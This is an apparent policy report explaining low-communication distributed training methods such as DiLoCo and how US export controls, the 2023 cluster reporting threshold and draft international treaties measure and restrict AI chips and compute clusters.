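Data parallelism is the common practice of splitting the data among groups of chips and averaging their corrections, called gradients, after each step. Each group needs a complete copy of the model. A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, regardless of how many tokens it processed in that step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes data parallelism as the simplest way to spread training over several sites, and reports that Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings.

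### Averaging at every step

The usual method of averaging arranges the participants in a ring. Each passes pieces of the gradients to its neighbour in two rounds, first to add them up and then to share the totals. With *N* participants, each sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the full set of gradients, or almost 400 gigabytes when *N* is large. Sending that much over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 32 seconds. If the computing in each step took 20 seconds, the chips would be idle for 32 seconds out of every 52.

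A link 100 times as fast would cut the wait to about 0.3 seconds, and a rich company could buy one. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, with the sites averaging at every step. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so the links would have to carry six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. The network would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

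Nobody has built anything of that size, but Nvidia has tested data parallelism on a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

### DiLoCo

The cheaper remedy is to average less often. Averaging once every 100 steps also cuts the averaging time in the example to about 0.3 seconds per step, without changing the link. But the copies of the model diverge between averages, and the average of several different models may be worse than any of them.

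Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to do this that works well for language models. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ, and has its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps, typically several hundred, without contacting the others.
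3. Site *i* subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, θ − θ*ᵢ*, sums up everything it has learned in the round.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to θ. It uses momentum, meaning that it also carries on partly in the direction of earlier rounds. All sites then start again from the result.

Step 5 matters a great deal. When the researchers simply averaged the models, the results were poor.

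In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model exchanged data once every 500 steps. They reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Exchanging data once every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

### Smaller and steadier exchanges

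DiLoCo reduces total traffic but sends it in bursts, and the sites sit idle during each one. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) modified the method so that the sites exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, keep training while the data travels, and send each number in four bits.

The researchers used the streaming method to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The streaming method exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 for ordinary training. Over a link of one gigabit per second, the run would have taken under nine hours with the streaming method and 1,097 hours with ordinary training.

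For the 100-billion-parameter example, using four-bit numbers reduces each exchange to 100 gigabytes. With one exchange every 100 steps, a one-gigabit-per-second link would need an average of eight seconds per step. If computing each step takes 20 seconds, the exchange can run in the background without adding any time.

Other methods still exchange data at every step but send only part of it. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them reaches about the same loss as full averaging and is substantially faster.

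The link can also be less reliable than telephone companies would accept. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that five bits per number were enough, and that training still worked with the link down for 2% of rounds. But the sender groups numbers into blocks that share a scale, and in one run, corrupting one scale bit in a million ended the training. The five-bit result comes from a network of only 22,000 parameters, and one bit was enough for a small language model early in training. The requirement for large models is therefore unknown.

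### What happens as sites are added

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss from ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
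| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More copies make the result worse, but less so for larger models. These percentages are small, but loss falls so slowly with extra computing that making up the difference takes much more of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing as a single site. That is a long extrapolation, and it ignores the improvement with model size. However, the penalty for four copies did not shrink between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters, although the researchers tuned the larger model less carefully.

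Only so many chips can usefully share one training step, too. Each step uses a batch of data to estimate the gradient, and a bigger batch gives a better estimate. Beyond the critical batch size, however, more data per step hardly helps, so adding chips no longer shortens training by much.

Using slower chips leaves each one with less work between exchanges, because a developer needs more of them to share the same batch. Epoch AI puts the critical batch size for its ten-gigawatt run at 1.1 billion tokens, or about 300 for each of the 3.7 million chips. With chips a third as fast, a developer would need 11 million to train at the same speed, and each would have only 100 tokens to work on between exchanges. The 1.1 billion figure is an extrapolation, about 17 times the largest batch that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives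 a more pessimistic estimate for large runs in general, in which moving data limits training beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations unless developers can use much larger batches. That is less than half the size of the ten-gigawatt run.

DiLoCo eases this limit somewhat. Charles and colleagues' formulas imply that, for a ten-billion-parameter model, the best batch size with four copies of the model is about 4.6 times that of ordinary training, so more chips can work at once.

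Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth that much larger models would need. Ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model needs 127 gigabits per second between sites to keep chips busy at least half the time, but only 2 if the sites exchange updates every 100 steps. Keeping chips busy 95% of the time requires 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 34 with the less frequent exchanges.

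### Slow and failing sites

In all these versions, a site that finishes early has to wait for the others. Google's latest design, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes this wait by having a separate program on ordinary processors do the averaging. The program collects parameters from whichever sites are ready, allows the rest a short grace period if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue training.

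If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, the new method kept eight groups of chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could drop the failed parts and continue. A five-billion-parameter model trained with the new method under these simulated failures averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on image tests, compared with 69.7% and 59.4% for the ordinary model.

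The team also combined two generations of Google's chips in one run. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% of random variation. The mixed system never had to stop and scored 55.3% on text, compared with 54.4% when every group waited for the slowest. Without the grace period, the score on image tests fell from 37.0% to 25.7%.

So an owner of older chips can add them to a training run on newer ones. But 18% is a small difference. Huawei's 910C is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and nobody has shown that the method works with a gap that large.

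*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of two to five gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

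### Runs over the public internet

Volunteers and start-ups have used the same ideas to train models on computers that belong to many different owners. The sites that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, exchanged eight-bit numbers once every 100 steps. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes, about a sixth of their total time, exchanging data.

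*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the next record, a model seven times as large, with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could help to train it over an ordinary internet connection. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) sets out the training method, which sends only a selection of the numbers in each update. At most 20 participants trained at once, exchanging updates every 30 steps. The developers found the model broadly competitive with centrally trained ones of similar size. However, they did not train an equivalent model in one data centre, and one of the models they compared it with, Meta's LLaMA-2, dates from 2023.

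| Run | Parameters | Copies | Link between sites | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | Exchange every 500 steps | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 1 gigabit/s, simulated | Loss 2.45 in both |
| Scaling study, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | Exchange every 30 steps | Loss 2.096 against 2.090 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | Public internet | No matched run |
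| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | Up to 12 billion | 4 regions for the largest | 2–5 gigabits/s | 64.1% against 64.4% on tests of Google's Gemma 4 models |

Training Covenant-72B on about a trillion tokens took about 4 × 10^23 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took over 1,000 times as many. The methods have therefore matched ordinary training only on models that used far less computation than frontier models.

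### Reinforcement learning and everyday use

After this first stage, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The chips spend most of their time generating answers, which needs very little communication between sites. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes, whereas the gradients of even a 32-billion-parameter model are 64 gigabytes.

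The sites that generate answers need fresh copies of the model from time to time, but the copies can arrive late. Developers often let these sites use a version two to five training steps old, so they can keep working while a new copy is sent. Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, with answers from more than 800 computers. The computers that generated answers used four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training.

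Serving customers is easier still, because each request is independent and a company can send it to any site that has the model. Within a site, a large mixture-of-experts model may still need fast links between chips, as DeepSeek-R1 does on CloudMatrix. Slow long-distance links therefore mainly hinder the first stage of training, which takes a smaller share of computing as reinforcement learning grows.

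### Home computers and mid-sized data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies training across several of their own data centres from communities pooling computers over the internet, two developments that people often confuse. Regulators have much more to fear from the large companies' training, at least for frontier models.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. One reason is memory, because DiLoCo requires each site to hold a working copy of the model. In standard formats, the parameters and the optimiser's records take 12 bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1,200 gigabytes, the memory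 of 15 H100s, while a gaming processor with 32 gigabytes could train a model with fewer than three billion. Another reason is bandwidth, since a typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism.

Neither slow links nor the size of large models rules out training over the internet. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company with a commercial interest in the idea, says that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre but that there is no fundamental technical barrier. Pluralis splits models by layer so that no participant has to hold a whole one. It has compressed the traffic between layers up to a hundredfold and trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters with volunteers.

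The shortage of owners willing to contribute their computers looks harder to overcome. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 exaflop/s. At that rate it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the number used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models, but doubts that they will catch up this decade. Aarne and Petrie are therefore probably right about the frontier, though "ever" is a strong claim when decentralised training is growing so fast. A rule that applies only to big data centres will also fail to cover a growing range of smaller models.

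Their argument does not apply to mid-sized data centres, which have plenty of memory and can rent or lay fibre. Google's 12-billion-parameter run and Nvidia's test both used sites far apart, and a legal rule that counts only machines at one location would treat each site separately. If 100 of Huawei's supernode customers, with about 1,000 chips each, pooled their chips using DiLoCo, Epoch AI's rule of thumb suggests that the 100,000 chips would do the work of about 40,000 in one place. With enough fibre to average their updates at every step, the customers could avoid most of that loss.

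## US rules on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the fastest AI chips to China. It has revised the rules almost every year since, usually by changing what it measures. The first version was based on a chip's speed and its links to other chips. Later versions added speed per square millimetre of silicon, memory bandwidth and, in November 2026, the total computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese customers.

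### A limit on speed and links

The department gave Nvidia and AMD some warning by sending them notices in late August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Under the rule that followed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise it, a chip needed a licence only if it both could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other devices and had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

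With 16-bit numbers, an H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bit length, so the TPP stays about the same. The A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, which was just above the limit.

Considering links made sense because large clusters depend on them. But the rule covered only chips that had both fast computing and fast links, so a designer could avoid it at any computing speed by slowing the links. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which were otherwise almost identical to the A100 and H100. It also cut the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI. For about a year, Chinese companies could buy chips with the H100's full computing speed for AI work.

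### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a few thousand H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek-R1, so the chips constantly send each other data about individual tokens. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this traffic by limiting how many servers could receive each token's data and by sending some of the data as 8-bit numbers. They also avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links. The chips worked on two portions of data at once, doing arithmetic on one while sending data from the other, so much of the remaining traffic didn't hold up the arithmetic.

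If a training step needs ten seconds of arithmetic and eight of communication, it takes 18 seconds when one follows the other and ten when they overlap completely. With complete overlap, slightly slower links would not lengthen the step, but links half as fast would make both communication and the step take 16 seconds. To slow training, a limit on link speed therefore has to make communication take longer than arithmetic, even after good engineers have reduced the communication.

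Such a limit also affects slow chips less than fast ones. A chip a third as fast would need 30 seconds for the same arithmetic, so 16 seconds of communication could take place during that time without causing a delay. A developer would need more of these chips, which would add some traffic, but each could work with slower links.

DeepSeek's success shows that engineers can work around slow links between chips. It provides little evidence about whether they can work around slow processors, because the H800s it used do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s.

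### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 relevant comments on the first rule, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. In a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023, the bureau dropped the condition about links, so the A800 and H800 needed licences because of their TPP alone. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

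The table shows the thresholds that Del Sozzo and colleagues give. The lower category covers chips just below the main limit. When the bureau created it, exporters had to notify the government before selling some of these chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The bureau also exempted consumer chips.

| TPP | Main category | Lower category | Outside both |
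|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never | Never | Any density |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | Below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | Any density | Never | Never |

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with many small ones. A chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 20. If a manufacturer divided the same circuits among ten chips of 80 square millimetres, each would have a TPP of 1,600, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 20, so it would need a licence. To get below 3.2, each small chip would have to cover more than 500 square millimetres. The ten together would then need over 5,000 square millimetres of silicon to match the TPP of the original 800-square-millimetre chip.

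However, the test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, so ten chips just under that level can match an H100's peak speed without a licence. The buyer then has to connect ten times as many chips, but the thresholds do not limit the number.

Nvidia's H20 shows how closely a designer can fit a chip to such a table. Its TPP is about 2,370, which is 15% of the H100's and just under 2,400. A chip with that score is outside both categories only if its area is more than about 740 square millimetres, so Nvidia had to use a very large piece of silicon for a slow chip.

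Chips made with older processes also stay under the density thresholds more easily. *Defying Moore* estimates that a circuit moved from 5 nanometres back to 12 takes up about 4.5 times the area and runs at about half the speed, so its density falls to roughly a ninth. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 610 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of 304 and a density of 0.5, both far below the thresholds.

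### Supercomputers

The 2022 rule also controlled supercomputers, which it defined by peak speed in 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic within a given volume. An exporter who knows a chip will go into such a machine in China needs a licence, even if the chip is too slow to meet the AI thresholds. In 2023 the bureau extended this control from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo.

The limit on volume keeps a scattered collection of ordinary servers from counting as one supercomputer. But it also favors bulky machines, just as performance density favors bulky chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, has only about a tenth as much computing speed per rack as Nvidia's NVL72. So if two clusters are equally fast, the one with slower chips is less likely to meet the definition. The definition's number formats also suit AI poorly, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit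 arithmetic had become a low priority for Nvidia's designers.

### Memory and foundries

In December 2024 the bureau turned to the parts that Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes two measures announced on 2 December, one of which added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

The other introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Exporters need a licence for any HBM stack that supplies more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre it covers. A stack of 100 square millimetres could therefore supply up to 200 gigabytes per second without needing a licence. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exporters can generally still sell HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but HBM2e and everything newer is restricted.

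The control covers memory sold separately. If a processor comes with HBM in the same package, the rules consider only the processor's own TPP and density. Huawei therefore could not freely import the memory for its Ascends, while Chinese customers could still import H20s with modern memory attached.

The bureau restricted the part that now limits Huawei's production most, but only after Chinese companies had built up a large stockpile. It had recognized this danger a year earlier, when it defended the haste of its 2023 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

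The silicon in most of Huawei's 910Cs came from TSMC, and in January 2025 the bureau issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Under this rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in the main restricted category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome that presumption, which rely on officially approved or authorised designers or on approved packaging companies. The manufacturer now bears the burden of proof and cannot simply accept a customer's description of a chip.

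### From the Diffusion rule to the H200

A day before the foundry rule, the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small buyers. A small buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That is about 1,700 H100s, or a larger number of slower chips. This limit applied to the combined performance of a buyer's chips, whereas the controls of the previous two years had measured single chips.

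The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

US policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth, which the published thresholds did not cover. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25% fee paid to the United States.

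The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. Officials used to refuse licences to export such chips to China by default, and now they review applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, is well within both limits. Chips with up to four times the 2023 TPP limit can now go to China with a licence.

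The bureau also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

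Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how the change affects a buyer who uses more chips to make up for weaker ones. Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, so matching one B300 takes about 24 H20s, which together cost about five times as much. Matching it with H200s takes only 3.5 chips, at about 2.6 times the price. The H20's gap is very difficult to close by adding chips, but the H200's is about as large as the gap between Huawei's 910C and a Blackwell chip, which Huawei overcame with CloudMatrix.

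### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to acquire restricted chips even for a data centre outside China, such as one in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed this requirement in May 2026. But the same company could legally rent the chips from a Malaysian owner. Ansari had pointed out in April that the controls did not provide a way to prevent this.

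By August, the bureau was mapping such rentals. It did so because the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Officials will decide on applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts to customers are exempt. The bureau also now requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and has formally withdrawn the Diffusion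 rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 210 B300s, or about 760 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt at the servers. At 50% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. This is eight times the computing used to train the volunteers' Covenant-72B, but less than one percent of that used for Grok 4. A Chinese developer who stays below the limit can still rent enough computing for useful research, but not enough to train a frontier model.

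Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Ordinary cloud regions run by one company may well meet this test. It is less clear whether the test covers sites that train separate copies of a model and exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. The comment period ends in January 2027, and the firm advises companies to ask before then how linked sites should be added up.

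The limit also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought H100s for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer, the change of use can require a licence. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule appeared (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

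The November rule still depends on controlling the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by letting the government control remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

### Scarcity and substitution

Supporters of the controls can point out that computing power is scarce in China. Huawei will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that in early November Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's computing power by renting it abroad or buying cards that complied with the limits, and that both were running short. The black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Companies would be unlikely to pay such prices if clusters of older or Chinese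 chips were an adequate replacement.

Smuggling only partly weakens this case. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If the figure refers to power at the servers, that is about 1.2 million H100s, or the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s if all the chips were of a recent generation. Nvidia will produce ten times the larger figure in 2026 alone.

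Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the controls push China to develop its own technology and are unlikely to preserve a US lead for long. They compare the controls with Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, which did not stop rival industries from growing in the United States and Europe. Huawei's fast network, China's own HBM and DeepSeek's training methods fit this argument. A ban also guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers help improve the software for Chinese chips.

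The disagreement is largely about whether demand or manufacturing limits China's chip output. Manufacturing is the limit at present, so refusing to sell an H200 to a Chinese company does not lead to another Ascend being made this year, while approving the sale adds to China's total. Better Chinese memory and lithography machines could change this, and Chinese chipmakers' sales to customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips help pay for developing them. The historical comparison is weak on timing, because mechanics abroad could copy a spinning machine, but Chinese companies will probably not have their own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The controls on manufacturing equipment and HBM therefore do more to prevent substitution than the controls on finished chips, which by themselves mainly encourage it.

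### How far the rules reach older chips

The main thresholds cover some older chips. The A100 is six years old and still needs a licence for China because its TPP is just above the threshold of 4,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 2022 or 2025 thresholds cover most of Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2020 onwards, but none from before 2019. The AI thresholds would allow a company to sell a Chinese buyer any number of P100s, 52 of which equal one H100 in peak speed.

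Even the rules that count total computing power apply only to restricted chips. The November rule covers only the supply of chips in the main or lower category, so a data centre of any size filled with P100s could serve Chinese customers without a licence. The Diffusion rule would have limited how much of their computing power some large companies could install in certain countries, but it would have counted only chips in the main category, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

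The supercomputer control and the Entity List do cover slow chips, because they depend on where the chips are going. But the supercomputer control applies only if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a machine that meets the definition, and the Entity List only if the exporter knows that the buyer is a listed organisation.

The United States cannot rely on licensing to control the chips that China makes for itself, but it can restrict the equipment and memory used to make them. Those restrictions are the part of US policy that matters most for new chips made on an older process.

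## Counting the computing power of whole clusters

A rule can instead add up the computing power of a whole cluster, so that even chips as slow as Nvidia's P100 count towards the total. This resembles the proposal in 2000 to count a computer's processors, except that faster chips count for more. The US government adopted a test of this kind in 2023 and dropped it less than 15 months later. Several proposals for international agreements rely on such a test.

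### The 2023 reporting threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies and other owners to report large computing clusters to the government, including each one's location and computing power. They did not need permission to build or use one. The order provisionally defined a large cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

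Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) takes about 40,000 Nvidia B200s, 101,000 H100s, 128,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 320,000 A100s, so a company could not avoid reporting by choosing older chips. At 50% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth of the size, which its owner would not have had to report, could train the same model in under eight months, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

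The order did not specify how many bits each number should have, and about 50,000 H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Chipmakers also quote speeds "with sparsity", which are twice as high because they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and 25,000 H100s would be enough by that measure. The words "for training AI" narrow the choice somewhat, since developers do not train in every format a chip offers, but the owner of 60,000 H100s could still have argued that the cluster was above the threshold or below it.

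The networking condition distinguishes a cluster from a building of unrelated servers. It also exempts a cluster of any size whose links are slower, although methods such as DiLoCo can train a model over links far slower than 100 gigabits per second. The single-site condition exempts neighbouring data centres that work together. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would together have had 1.2 times the threshold, but neither would have had to report.

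In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, with quarterly reports that also covered plans for the next six months. The proposal excluded sparsity from the count but still did not specify the length of the numbers. It dropped the single-site condition, so two data centres joined by fast fibre could have counted as one cluster. But it also raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted more clusters with older networks. Each processor in Sunway TaihuLight, for instance, could exchange 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) per second with the rest of the machine, enough to meet the order's networking condition but not the proposal's.

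President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

### Limits in draft treaties

Most treaty proposals set lower limits because they aim to prevent dangerous training, not merely to learn about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which limit the speed of a cluster: the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts these three proposals' limits into numbers of chips, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

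| Proposal and consequence | Operations per second | H100s | A100s | Ascend 910Cs | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| *A Narrow Path*: licence | 10^17 | 100 | 320 | 128 | 40 |
| *Keep the Future Human*: licence | 10^18 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,280 | 400 |
| *A Narrow Path*: ban | 10^19 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 12,800 | 4,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*: ban | 10^20 | 101,000 | 320,000 | 128,000 | 40,000 |

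MIRI's limit is more than 6,000 times lower than the one in the US order. Anyone with a cluster above the limit would have to move it to a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. One CloudMatrix 384 would exceed the limit, and so would three ordinary eight-H100 servers in the same building.

The limit is meant to make forbidden training impractically slow. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, the chips would need almost two years to reach 10^24.

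The US order required owners to report a cluster only if it met all three of the order's conditions. The treaty instead counts chips together if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over any network. Two distant sites that train one model over slow links would therefore count as one cluster.

Inspectors might still find it hard to prove that small, scattered groups of chips were working together. MIRI therefore added a memory limit, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster now also needs monitoring if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects this limit to nearly double the cost of a hidden network.

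### Converting older chips into H100-equivalents

The treaty converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's, which is 15,824. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, a P100 as 0.02, an Ascend 910C as about 0.8 and a B200 as about 2.5. A chip's TPP is about the same in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which removes most of the ambiguity in the US order.

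Scher and colleagues concede that memory and other features matter too, but consider speed the most relevant measure. The choice of measure can considerably change how chips compare. A 910C in CloudMatrix has 31% of the arithmetic speed, 39% of the memory bandwidth and 68% of the memory capacity of a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's NVL72. So 1,000 910Cs count as 310 Blackwell chips by speed, but 680 by memory capacity.

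For some older chips, the new memory limit is stricter than the speed limit. Nvidia sold a version of the A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as an H100. The speed limit would allow an owner to keep 50 of these chips, but the memory limit would allow only 16.

Links between chips are harder to convert, because their value depends on how the owner connects the chips. Nvidia's H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower links. Suppose Huawei put CloudMatrix's 384 chips into 48 servers in one building and never connected the servers. The chips would have the same score as CloudMatrix, but they could not run a large model nearly as well.

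Chips with immature software also fall further short of their peak speed, so a count based on peak speed tends to overstate what a cluster of Ascends can do. For an inspector, overstating is safer than understating, but it means the owner reaches the limit with less useful computing power.

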